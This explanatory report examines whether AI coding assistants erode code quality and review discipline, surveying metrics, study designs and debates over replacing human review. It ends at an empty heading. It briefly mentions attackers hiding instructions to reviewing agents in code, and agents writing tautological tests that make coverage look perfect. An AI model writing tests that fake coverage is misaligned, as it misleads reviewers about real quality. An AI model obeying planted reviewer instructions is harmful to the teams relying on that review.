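# Whether AI coding assistants degrade code quality and review discipline in well-run software teams

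## What code quality and review discipline mean, and how they are measured

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write or edit code for a software developer. The simplest ones finish a line as the developer types. The most capable, called coding agents, take a task, edit several files, run the tests and propose a finished change with little help. Almost all professional developers now use such tools, and researchers and practitioners disagree about whether careful teams produce worse code, or check it less well, as a result. They disagree partly because people use "quality" to mean different things. Many of the usual measures can also change for reasons unrelated to quality.

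### One change, from task to production

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers combine two discount codes on one order. A well-run team starts with a task, which is a short description of what the shop should do after the change, including awkward cases such as two discounts that together exceed the price. Everyone who works on the change later can compare the code with that description. A developer then writes the code on a separate copy of the codebase and adds tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The team reruns the tests on every later change, so they can also catch later edits that break the discount rule.

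Next the developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the shared codebase; Meta's engineers call it a diff. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the pull request as the mechanism that connects the code repository, the task list, code review and the automated checks. A server builds the software and runs the whole test suite. Many teams also run static analysis, which checks the code for likely faults without running it.

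In code review, someone other than the author reads the change. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe the usual cycle, in which reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises until everybody is satisfied or the author abandons the change. At Google, which they studied, every change is reviewed before it enters the main codebase, and most changes are small and have one reviewer.

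After approval, the developer merges the change, and deployment releases the new version to customers. Teams that deploy in small batches have few changes to check when something breaks. Monitoring tracks error rates, response times and failed payments so that the team notices a fault early and can roll the change back. These later steps matter more as the number of changes grows. When AI-assisted work more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged each month, the company revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

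### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared the motives for code review at Microsoft with its results. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the leading motive, but only a small proportion of comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned minor logic errors. Review did more than people expected to spread knowledge of the code, keep the team aware of changes, and produce better solutions. They also found that the main difficulty in reviewing was understanding the change.

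One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review to force developers to write code that others could understand, since later developers would learn from it. An automatic reviewer that caught every bug would therefore do only part of the work of review.

The habits of good review are also well established. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) lists small changes, a description of what changed and why, automated checks before a person looks, and reviewers who know the code but aren't always the same few experts. Teams often neglected these habits before AI arrived. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description.

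### Three generations of tools, and how much they write

Autocomplete proposes the next few lines, and the developer accepts or rejects each proposal. With an interactive agent, the developer describes a change in words, watches the agent edit files and run tests, and corrects it along the way. An autonomous agent takes a description of a feature, then writes the code and tests, debugs them and opens a pull request on its own. One product can offer several modes. GitHub Copilot began as autocomplete and now also opens pull requests.

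Autocomplete and autonomous agents differ in when a person first reads the code. Someone using autocomplete has at least glanced at every suggestion before submitting it, while the reviewer may be the first person to see any of an agent's code. A finding about one generation of assistants therefore may not hold for the next. Chen and Stratton (2026) estimate the effects of agents separately from those of earlier assistants in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*.

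How much code the tools write depends on what one counts. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they reported that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they themselves wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. The shares add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges, such as 21–40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.

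*State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), by the engineering-analytics vendor DX, draws on more than 500 of its client companies. It puts the AI-authored share of code at 24% in the last quarter of 2025, 34% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.7% in the second. DX staff explained in a podcast on the findings that this is a share of merged code. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

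Estimates of the share of pull requests that involve AI vary even more. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026, though a labelled request may contain lines that a person wrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports visible traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in open-source AI research repositories. That figure is a minimum, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Studies often compare "AI" with "human" pull requests in public repositories. For the same reason, the human group probably contains a good deal of AI-written code, which will tend to hide any difference between the groups.

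### Three things called quality

Customers want software with few defects in use, and the developers who inherit it want code that is easy to change. Both groups benefit from tests that would catch a mistake, although neither notices the tests until someone makes a mistake. Software can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a program may run without fault for ten years and still be so tangled that developers are afraid to edit it.

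| Quality | Measure | Definition | One way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few defects in use | Change failure rate | Share of deployed changes that cause a failure needing a fix or rollback | At a steady rate, twice the deployments still means twice the failures |
| Few defects in use | Revert share | Share of pull requests that undo an earlier merged change | It can fall merely because pull requests multiply |
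| Few defects in use | Bug-inducing commits | Changes that researchers trace as the origin of a bug that someone later fixed | Recent changes have had less time to reveal their bugs |
| Easy to change | Code churn | Code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it | Quick rewriting can reflect care or experiment |
| Easy to change | Cognitive complexity | Score for how hard code is to follow, rising with nesting and branching | The total grows with the codebase even if each part stays simple |
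| Easy to change | Static-analysis warnings | Likely faults or bad patterns that an inspecting program flags | Many warnings are harmless |
| Easy to change | Refactoring share | Share of changes that restructure code without altering what it does | A high share may mean there was a mess to clean up |
| Tests that catch mistakes | Test coverage | Share of the code that runs during the tests | A test can run a line without checking its result |
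| Tests that catch mistakes | Mutation score | Share of small, deliberately planted faults that make a test fail | Planted faults resemble slips, not misreadings of the task |

The change failure rate comes from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) pairs it with the rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident, and calls the two together "instability".

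Reverts are easier to count because the code's history records them, but they need more care to interpret. At a company studied by He and colleagues, the number of revert pull requests per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by 1.8. At those rates, a developer who had 100 pull requests, five of them reverts, would now have 180, seven of them reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 5% to 3.9%, even though the developer undoes 40% more changes. If the extra 80 pull requests were as large and risky as the original 100, changes have become safer. If they were trivial, or if the team now patches bad changes instead of undoing them, the lower share is little evidence of improvement. The figure also counts the pull requests that undo changes, not the ones being undone, so it cannot show whether AI or a person wrote the faulty code.

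Ease of change is the hardest of the three to measure because the consequences of hard-to-change code appear late. Complexity scores, warnings and technical debt (shortcuts that make later work slower or riskier) are indirect measures of it. A more direct method is to time a different developer adding a new feature to the code. Borg and colleagues have run such an experiment, which He and colleagues cite. Surveying developers is easier, but the results depend on which question they are asked. In DX's 2026 data, ratings of maintainability improved while developers' confidence in making changes fell, although the two had usually moved together.

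Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, but not whether they check the results properly. A test of the discount feature could apply two codes and check only that the shop returned some number. It would run every line and pass even if every customer paid the wrong price. A tautological test is also useless, because it works out the expected answer by calling the code it is supposed to check. A developer quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) complained that AI writes such tests in bulk "while making coverage look perfect". Mutation testing is stricter. A program plants a fault in the code, such as changing a plus to a minus, and the tests should then fail.

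### Coverage, depth and independence of review

Review discipline has three parts. Coverage is the share of pull requests that a person reviews before they are merged. Depth is how closely that person examines the change. Independence means the reviewer is someone other than the author.

Researchers cannot directly observe how thoroughly a reviewer has read a change, so they rely on indirect measures. He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, which contain at least one comment written by a person, from silent approvals, which contain none. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses approval rates, requests for changes, comments on particular lines, and the time a review takes. All of these measures are ambiguous. An expert may read a two-line fix properly and approve it without comment, and a three-day review may have spent nearly all of that time in a queue. *3100 Opinions on Code Review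 in an AI World* (2026) cautions that such measures may also miss the difficulty of the change and any review that took place elsewhere, for instance in a conversation. Bot activity also needs to be excluded. Bots produced about 38% of the review records at He and colleagues' company and about half of all comments, so including them would have greatly overstated how much reviewers discussed the code.

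*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* defines the review rate as the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. This measures coverage and independence but not depth. Coding agents make the author harder to identify. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Devin's work by its account name, but Claude Code's by a line crediting it as co-author. In a study that identifies authors by account name, a developer who gives Devin a task and then approves the result would therefore count as an independent reviewer, whereas a developer who did the same with Claude Code would usually count as the author, and a second person would have to review the change.

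### Which teams are well run, and who has studied them

In this report, a well-run team is one that already reviews its changes, tests automatically, works in small batches and tracks failures. This definition follows years of DORA research. In a foreword to the 2025 DORA report, Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, lists the technical practices behind frequent, reliable releases: automated builds, tests and deployment, and monitoring in production. He adds that teams must be able to release independently of one another and need a culture of learning.

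DORA's measures have no official pass mark. DORA sorts teams by cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar respondents. The industry habitually treats the results as benchmarks, which the analyst firm RedMonk calls a mistake.

Almost no study of AI tools selects teams for being well run. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues chose Python repositories with more than 100 stars on GitHub, which meas­ures popularity. Chen and Stratton's 718 firms are customers of Jellyfish, an engineering-analytics company. DX's clients have at least invested in measuring their work, but that does not guarantee careful review. The study by He and colleagues covered one company, chosen because its management had publicly set a target of doubling output with AI and because it opened its records.

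Readers therefore need to know how disciplined each study's teams were to begin with. One clue is whether the teams had to review changes. Google's process required it, whereas the tool Microsoft used when Sadowski and colleagues wrote let authors submit changes without approval. Another clue is how many changes skipped review before agents were in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that about one in five pull requests in the open-source repositories it studied had no formal review in early 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI use. A decline in quality there would be a poor guide to a team that reviews everything, and a lax team could not rely on a reassuring result from a strict one.

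### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the tool, so any difference in results comes from the tool or from chance. But the results apply only to the people, tasks and tools in the trial. He and colleagues summarise trials in which developers finished tasks 21–56% faster with AI, alongside a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. These studies differed in their people, tasks and tools. Most trials are also too short to show whether customers run into bugs or later developers struggle with the code.

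Companies rarely hand out tools by lot, and for them researchers often use a staggered difference-in-differences study. It compares the change in adopters' results with the change among those who have not yet adopted, when adoption dates differ. Suppose one firm adopts an assistant and its change failure rate goes from 2% to 3%. Over the same months, the rate at a second firm that has not yet adopted goes from 2% to 2.5%. The adopter's rate rose by one point, but half a point seems to have been happening anyway:

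(3% − 2%) − (2.5% − 2%) = 0.5 percentage points.

That half point is the estimated effect, provided both firms' figures would otherwise have changed by the same amount, a condition statisticians call parallel trends. If the adopter was also replacing its payment system that spring, the condition fails and the estimate is wrong. Researchers check whether the two groups' figures moved together before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still unproven.

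Only a study with many firms, or very many deployments, can detect an effect of half a percentage point. If two firms each made 1,000 deployments in each period, the standard error of this estimate (its typical error from chance alone) would be almost a full point, twice the effect. Such noise is visible among DX's clients, many of which now see their failure rates swing by three points either way, against a benchmark of 4%.

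A less obvious limitation of the design is that it cancels out any change that affects everyone at once. He and colleagues compared developers inside one company, where 82% of pull requests received an automated review after June 2025, whether or not the author used AI that month. Their estimates of the effect of adoption therefore exclude any effect of automated review, as they point out. A comparison between firms, like Chen and Stratton's, can detect such company-wide changes, but the units it compares differ in more ways than colleagues do. Results also depend on the statistical method. When an effect grows over time, early adopters are a poor comparison group for late ones, and correcting for this can shrink the estimate considerably. He and colleagues' estimates of the average gain in pull requests after adoption range from about 14% to about 42% across methods.

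Vendors such as DX publish correlations from their customers' data. These data are large and recent, and are useful for showing how common something is or whether it is rising or falling. They are weak evidence about causes, because heavy users of AI already differed from other developers before they had it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, early adopters opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before adoption, by nearly two standard deviations, so a simple chart of AI use against output would have made that whole gap look like an effect of the tools. DX warns that its averages hide differences between teams, that some of its data are self-reports, and that its sample leans towards companies that pay to measure productivity.

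A survey records what people do and believe. DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 is therefore good evidence that 30% of respondents have little or no trust in AI-generated code. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the report's summary that AI "still increases delivery instability". RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's more exact wording, which is that of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one with higher AI adoption will *report* more instability. This estimate compares different people's answers at one point in time. Teams already in trouble may have turned to AI for help, and with a single round of answers, a researcher can adjust only for the differences the questionnaire asked about.

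## Three positions and the points on which they part

Nearly everyone agrees that AI has made code much quicker to write. In *Writing code is cheap now*, the developer Simon Willison notes that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code have always taken most developers a day or more, and that many engineering habits developed because of this. Code review is one of those habits, and people disagree about how faster coding will affect it. Some expect standards to erode, even in careful teams. Others expect the tools to amplify a team's existing practices, good or bad. A third group thinks specifications, tests and automated checks should replace most human reading of code. Several of the writers below hold parts of more than one position.

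### Erosion: output outgrows attention

Code review used to keep pace with writing without anyone planning it. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in the time a person takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

The open-source developer Armin Ronacher treats this as a queueing problem in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). If work arrives faster than a team can process it, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose a team opens 20 pull requests a week and has time to read 25 carefully. With agents, it opens 40. The backlog then grows by 15 a week and reaches 150 after ten weeks, with some pull requests too out of date to merge. The team could keep up by spending about 60% as long on each one, but then it would no longer be reading carefully.

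Ronacher gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. He compares making room for a longer queue to buying a bigger bathtub to stop an overflow. He recommends backpressure (making the people who send work slow down) and load shedding (turning some work away). Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust.

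AI-written code may also need closer reading than its polish suggests. GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, has found duplication rising and reuse falling. "Every time you want something, AI creates a new package for it," its chief executive, Bill Harding, says in LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). A team may end up with five similar versions of the same thing. In the online shop from the earlier example, three functions might each calculate a discount, and a developer who corrects one could leave the other two wrong. A reviewer can easily miss the duplication because each new function looks fine on its own.

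Harding also complains that agents write code that never reports an error, however strange its input. If a price is missing, for instance, such code might substitute zero and continue. The shop would then give the item away without triggering any error alerts. Maintainers later have to work out which error handling someone added for a reason and which the agent added to be safe.

Reviewers also lose the explanation a human author could give of why the code is the way it is. An agent may have weighed alternatives, but Osmani says the tool usually discards that reasoning once the change is ready, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He thinks better tools can fix this by attaching a record of what the agent tried and ruled out.

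The last step in the argument is that review discipline slips without any team deciding to stop reading the code. On this account, reviewers fall behind and begin to approve changes that look right and pass the tests, and after a while everyone treats that as normal. Osmani, relying on the analytics vendor Faros AI, says that teams with mature practices suffered as much as the rest, which would mean that being well run offers no protection.

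However, that doesn't follow from the queue alone. A team that limits its open pull requests, as Ronacher advises, can keep reading them carefully by giving up some of the extra speed. To predict decline in well-run teams, one must also assume that they won't give up that speed. That is plausible where managers want to see results from AI, as at He and colleagues' company with its target of doubling output.

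### Amplification: the tools magnify what a team already is

The second position takes its name from DORA, whose 2025 report describes AI as an amplifier that "magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones".

Viktor Farcic, a host of the DevOps Paradox podcast, explains in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) that an agent adding a feature imitates how the team already works. If the codebase is full of flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, the agent writes more of them. By the same reasoning, an agent working in a tidy, well-tested codebase has better examples to copy.

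Another is how quickly a team discovers mistakes. In his foreword to the DORA report, Gene Kim compares a developer new to AI with someone who has only ever walked at four miles an hour and will crash a car at fifty without practice. He concludes that teams need faster feedback than ever, as well as the independent releases and culture of learning that he already recommended. If a team tests only once a month, an agent may build ten more changes on a faulty one, and the team may have to undo all ten. Tests that run in minutes let the team stop the agent before then.

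Kim cites a trial at Adidas in which teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems gained from AI, while teams tied to the company's central business software saw little or no benefit. Adidas measured the gains in commits, pull requests and speed of delivery, so the trial is evidence about output, not code quality.

Good teams might even do better than before, because agents let them make repairs in less of their own time. In *AI should help us produce better code*, Willison writes that "shipping worse code with agents is a choice." He observes that many repairs are simple but slow, such as renaming a concept that was poorly named early on or changing an interface that dozens of files use. Teams usually put new features ahead of such work. An agent can do it in the background, and Willison then reviews the result in a pull request and merges it, asks for changes or throws it away.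 He also has agents build trial versions of a system and run heavy simulated traffic against them before he commits to a design.

The same time savings should help with tests, which teams also skip for lack of time. But someone still has to judge each clean-up and new test, which adds to the reading that, according to Ronacher, teams already can't keep up with. Supporters of the amplification view also differ on how much human review to keep. The summary in *AI is an Amplifier* of a 2026 talk by DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, includes code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders must move beyond.

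"Amplifier" can mean that AI tools make good teams better and bad teams worse, or that they harm both but harm good teams less. Suppose a strong team has a change failure rate of 4% and a weak team has one of 10%. After both adopt AI, the weak team's rate might rise to 15%. If the strong team's rate falls to 3%, the tools have helped it. If it rises to 5%, good practice has limited the damage without preventing it. The gap between the teams widens in both cases, from 6 points to 12 or to 10, so only the change in the strong team's own rate shows whether it benefited.

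The idea is also hard to refute after the fact. If a respected team gets worse, a supporter can say it must have had a hidden weakness. A fair test would rate teams before they adopt the tools and track the teams afterward. DORA's survey cannot do this because it collected only one round of answers. Heavier users of AI report greater instability, which DORA itself attributes to teams whose systems have not yet adapted.

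### Replacement: Monperrus's argument against code review

The third group doubts that human review ever caught very much. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), the Microsoft engineers Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford drew on experience and data from the company. They wrote that review is often the slowest part of getting a change into the codebase and often misses functional faults that should block a change. Their claim is milder than their title, since "often" leaves room for reviews that do find such faults.

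The fullest case for replacement is *The End of Code Review* (2026) by Martin Monperrus, a software-engineering researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He draws on existing studies and doesn't add a new one. His argument has three steps.

**Agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people.** Monperrus lists four goals: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He also discusses security. A human reviewer usually reads the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests, the code's history and its documentation. It can also write a fix, rerun the tests and write an explanation for the team, at any hour and without tiring.

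Monperrus's main evidence of capability is SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects that an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass. In about two years, the best systems went from solving under 2% of them to over 70%. But SWE-bench gives the agent a problem that somebody has already reported, so it doesn't test whether the agent can notice unreported problems, as a reviewer must. Monperrus also cites studies that rate models' review comments as comparable to those of trained people. Yet in a longer version of the paper, he lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as research still to do, and says that without it, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". He gives no separate argument that agents can keep a team aware of changes.

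**Human review of agents' code doesn't work.** Monperrus argues that a model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error that a human reader is unlikely to see. Reviewers approve the change because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. Meanwhile, the review queue grows as code is written faster. This is almost exactly the erosion argument, but it leads to the opposite conclusion, since Ronacher would slow the writing down to protect human understanding, while Monperrus would stop requiring people to read the code. Monperrus supports the claim that reviewers approve agents' code without real scrutiny by citing the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents and so cannot show how people review their work.

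**The costs of human review now exceed its benefits for routine changes.** Monperrus estimates that developers in large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and changes wait while they do it. In return, the team gets whatever faults a person catches that agents have missed. Human review is worth its cost, on this reasoning, when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the person catches a fault the agents missed, L is the loss the team avoids by catching it, and c is the cost of the review. If a review costs $50 and a typical fault costs $5,000, human review pays when it catches such a fault in more than one change in a hundred. If the change handles payments and a fault could cost $500,000, one catch in ten thousand changes is enough.

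The formula shows why Monperrus keeps human reviewers for risky changes. The weak point of his third step is the claim that p is already too low for routine changes, because the comparison of agents and people needed to measure p is missing. The formula also leaves out any benefit of review other than catching faults, since L covers only faults.

Under Monperrus's scheme, agents would sign off on most features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactorings. They would have to report test coverage, security scans and their reasoning. People would decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and code that a named person must answer for by law. Teams would track the share of known defects that agents catch and the share that reach production despite their approval.

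Monperrus himself considers several objections. An agent may approve a fault without any sign of doubt, so he would run several independent agents and require all of them to agree. If three agents each missed 20% of faults independently, all three would miss 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all missed the same faults, they would still miss 20%. He calls such shared failures an open research question. He also admits that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that no complete defence exists.

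Others in the same camp have begun to try it, including Ankit Jain, chief executive of Aviator, which sells tools for shipping AI-generated code. In Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, he describes how his team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification with 65 acceptance criteria, which are conditions the finished software must meet. One agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent checked the result in six minutes and found that the code met 60 criteria, failed four and partly met one. Jain reports no independent check of the 60 passes, and the second agent could test only for what the team had written down.

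In *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die*, Looney argues that reviewers used to do several jobs at once by reading a change, and that teams should now use a separate method for each job. To find defects, for instance, teams would use independent AI review, manual testing of the product, and tests that the coding agent did not write and a person has checked.

### The reply: knowledge, judgement and responsibility

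Critics of replacement answer that review has purposes other than finding faults. Bacchelli and Bird had already found that review did more to spread knowledge than developers expected. In *Party of One for Code Review*, Beck names four traditional reasons for review: catching bugs, sharing knowledge, keeping shared ownership of the code and holding to common standards. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) adds mentoring junior developers.

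Monperrus replies that agents can explain any file or decision on request, often better than a busy colleague would in a hurried comment. But only people who ask get those explanations, while reviewers have to learn about a change whether or not they are curious. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. Both would take up some of the time saved by dropping review.

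Another part of the reply is that review decides whether a change should exist at all. David Poll leads GitHub's code and review organisation, according to Aviator's *GitHub's David Poll on the Future of Code Review*. For five and a half years he ran a council that reviewed programming interfaces at Firebase, Google's app-development platform. He says its most valuable comments pointed out problems such as a new interface contradicting what the company had released the quarter before, and were never about bugs. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes Poll with approval and adds that review lets several people shape a product.

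Jain accepts that this judgement matters, but says a 500-line change is the wrong place for it, because someone should have made the decision before any code existed. Monperrus likewise assigns architecture to design documents and dedicated design reviews. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, largely agrees with them. He runs a set of reviewing agents himself and thinks line-by-line human inspection is finished. But he objects that Monperrus reserves human judgement for unusual cases, when somebody has to decide what "correct" means for every change that matters. If the shop's specification omits the rule that two discounts must not bring a price below zero, an agent can follow it exactly and still lose the shop money.

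Responsibility is the hardest point for the replacement camp. GitHub describes the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. Ronacher expects machines to review code too, but he thinks they should do so while they write it, so that the code has already passed the toughest check a machine can offer before it reaches a person. Someone must still take responsibility for the code, and to do that they have to understand it. He fears that software will repeat what happened to cloth in the industrial revolution, when responsibility for a bad piece passed from the weaver to the factory, which simply replaced the piece.

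Monperrus answers that automated tests already block releases without a named person responsible for each result. That is true, but a person has usually approved the change as well, so the precedent is weaker than it looks. He accepts that more work is needed on who is liable when an agent approves a harmful change, and Jain calls accountability "currently unresolved".

For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 100 developers at five companies how they expected code review to change over the next five years. Most expected human review to remain essential and to take at least as much effort as it does now, and almost all expected language models to take part in it. Dorner and colleagues see a long-term risk to understanding, accountability and trust.

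Osmani proposes a compromise in which how much code people read depends on how much harm a faulty change could do, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. A lone developer with no users could leave nearly all the reading to agents. A team that maintains a large, old system would still have people read the parts where mistakes could do serious harm. This is close to what Monperrus recommends for risky code, so the main disagreement is about how many changes count as routine.

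### What practitioners dispute

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to turn this debate into testable causal claims. They collected 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles, pairing each search query for articles with one for the opposite view to avoid favouring one side. They used a language model to remove documents that weren't about code review, then kept only the roughly 9,100 from 2025 and 2026. From these, they randomly sampled 1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles.

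Three language-model readers labelled each passage and attached a word-for-word quotation to every label. The researchers told one to read neutrally, one to look for ways in which AI might harm review, and one to look for ways in which it might help. From the resulting 4,838 labels the researchers built a causal model by hand. It has 26 factors, such as reviewers' workload and the depth of review, and 67 links between them. They gave 64 links a single direction, meaning that one factor either raises or lowers another, and marked three as contested:

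- **The effect of fully automated review on code quality.** Some practitioners say the tools catch real defects. Others say they catch matters of style and miss harder problems, such as faults that appear only under heavy use.
- **The effect of fully automated review on security.** Supporters praise the tools for finding weaknesses that span several files, while critics report confident warnings about code that is perfectly safe.
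- **The effect of review policy on waiting time.** A policy that sends only important changes to a person shortens the wait, and a policy that sends every change to a person lengthens it.

The contested links to quality and security are central to the replacement argument. Some of the 64 other links favour erosion. A heavier workload makes reviews shallower, and polished code makes reviewers less vigilant. Shallow reviews also leave people with a poorer understanding of the code, which makes their next review worse. One link, in which automated review undermines the spread of knowledge and shared ownership, directly contradicts Monperrus. But the researchers' overall conclusion is closer to amplification. They hold that whether agents help or harm depends on the skill of the team's reviewers and how the team organises review.

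None of this establishes that the links are real. The researchers studied what people write, which may differ from what people do. They warn that vendors and vocal early adopters are over-represented and that AI may have written some of the documents. The researchers settled on the direction of each single-direction link, and another team might have drawn it differently. They describe the result as a proposed theory for others to test.

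### What each position predicts

Erosion and replacement both predict that people will read less code, so evidence that they do cannot by itself decide between the two positions. The positions differ on what this means for defects and for later work on the code. Unlike both, amplification predicts that the effect depends on the team, so an average over many teams is a poor test of it. Several of the predictions below are inferred from the premises of the writers above, who did not state them explicitly.

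| Question | Erosion | Amplification | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to human review when output rises? | Reviews become shallower and silent approvals spread, even where review is compulsory | Teams with small changes and strict rules keep reading, while lax teams stop | People read less everywhere, at no cost where good automated checks take over |
| Can automated review stand in for human reading? | Only in part, because it shares the coding agent's blind spots and encourages people to read less | It helps where people still judge the results | Yes, for routine changes, if the reviewing agents are independent |
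| Do the people responsible still understand the code? | Less and less, well before users notice any fault | Yes, where the team still reviews and discusses design | They understand the specification and ask agents about the rest |
| Do tests still catch mistakes? | Tests multiply but check less, because agents fit them to their own code | Good teams get better tests, and weak teams get more bad ones | Yes, if someone other than the coding agent sets what they check |
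| Do more defects reach users? | Yes, in disciplined teams too | Fewer or no more in strong teams, more in weak ones | No, unless a team drops human review without putting other checks in place |
| Does the code become harder to change? | Yes, even while the software works well | It depends on the state of the code that agents copy | Line-by-line readability matters less, because agents can explain the code |
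| Do teams still refactor and reuse code? | Less, because new code costs less than adapting old code | Good teams refactor more, because agents make it cheap | Agents do it as routine work |
| What separates teams that gain from teams that lose? | Whether they limit the flow of new code | The practices they had before adopting the tools | The quality of their specifications and the independence of their checks |

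## What happens to human review when output rises

Two large studies from 2026 followed human review inside companies as AI tools raised output. At one software company, the share of changes that a person commented on fell by almost half. Across several hundred other firms, reviewers took longer over each change and commented more. Differences in how fast output grew and in what the researchers measured explain much of the apparent conflict.

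### A company with a target of doubling its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells businesses an online customer-support platform. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company didn't limit how many people could use its AI tools or how much they could use them. The researchers obtained the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

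The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output per developer by between 1.5 and the full 2.09. They give a range because part of the rise occurred at the same time among users and non-users of the tools. More people were also opening pull requests, so the company's total grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice the load.

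Over the period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review (one with a human comment) fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

These shares understate the change, because each is a share of a much larger total. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the company later had 310:

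| What people did | Of 100 earlier pull requests | Of 310 later ones | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | about 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved silently | 50 | about 146 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review | 11 | about 99 | 9 times |

Pull requests without a substantive review therefore rose from 61 to about 245. The numbers are approximate because the paper rounds several of the shares and may not have measured them over exactly the same months as the growth in volume.

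On average, reviewers commented on about as many changes as before, and most of the extra work went through without discussion. The number of commented reviews rose from 39 to 65, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of commented reviews per person rose only about 1.1 times (65 ÷ 39 ÷ 1.5). In the monthly records, the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, which the records can't show. But each reading would also have taken longer, since the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

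Human review had thinned across the company's work as a whole, but reviewers gave AI-authored changes no less attention than comparable changes from the same month. To test whether reviewers trusted the AI's code more, He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. After June 2025, people were no less likely to review the AI-authored ones, wrote about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The number of rounds of revision didn't change, which the researchers read as a sign that reviewers were more engaged, not that authors had more to redo. The AI-authored changes may also have been harder in ways the comparison missed, which could explain the extra comments and time.

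The company kept up with rising output by putting fewer changes through substantive review, and late in the period it began to let automated review approve some changes. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of pull requests were finished, counting from the first commit. That time climbed through 2025 to a peak near 66 hours and then fell. Among pull requests with a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours to about 114, and in 2026 it was still around 73.

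He and colleagues describe these trends in review but don't estimate their cause, because they had no similar company without AI for comparison. The target, the spread of automated review and the growth in AI-written code all came within a few months of one another. Overloaded reviewers may have gradually begun approving changes without comment, which would fit the erosion argument. Management may also have decided that people no longer needed to look at certain changes, a choice other companies could decline to make. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

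The company's review was also not especially strict in the earlier period, when about one pull request in nine had no human review and people approved half of all pull requests without comment.

### What happened after the changes were merged

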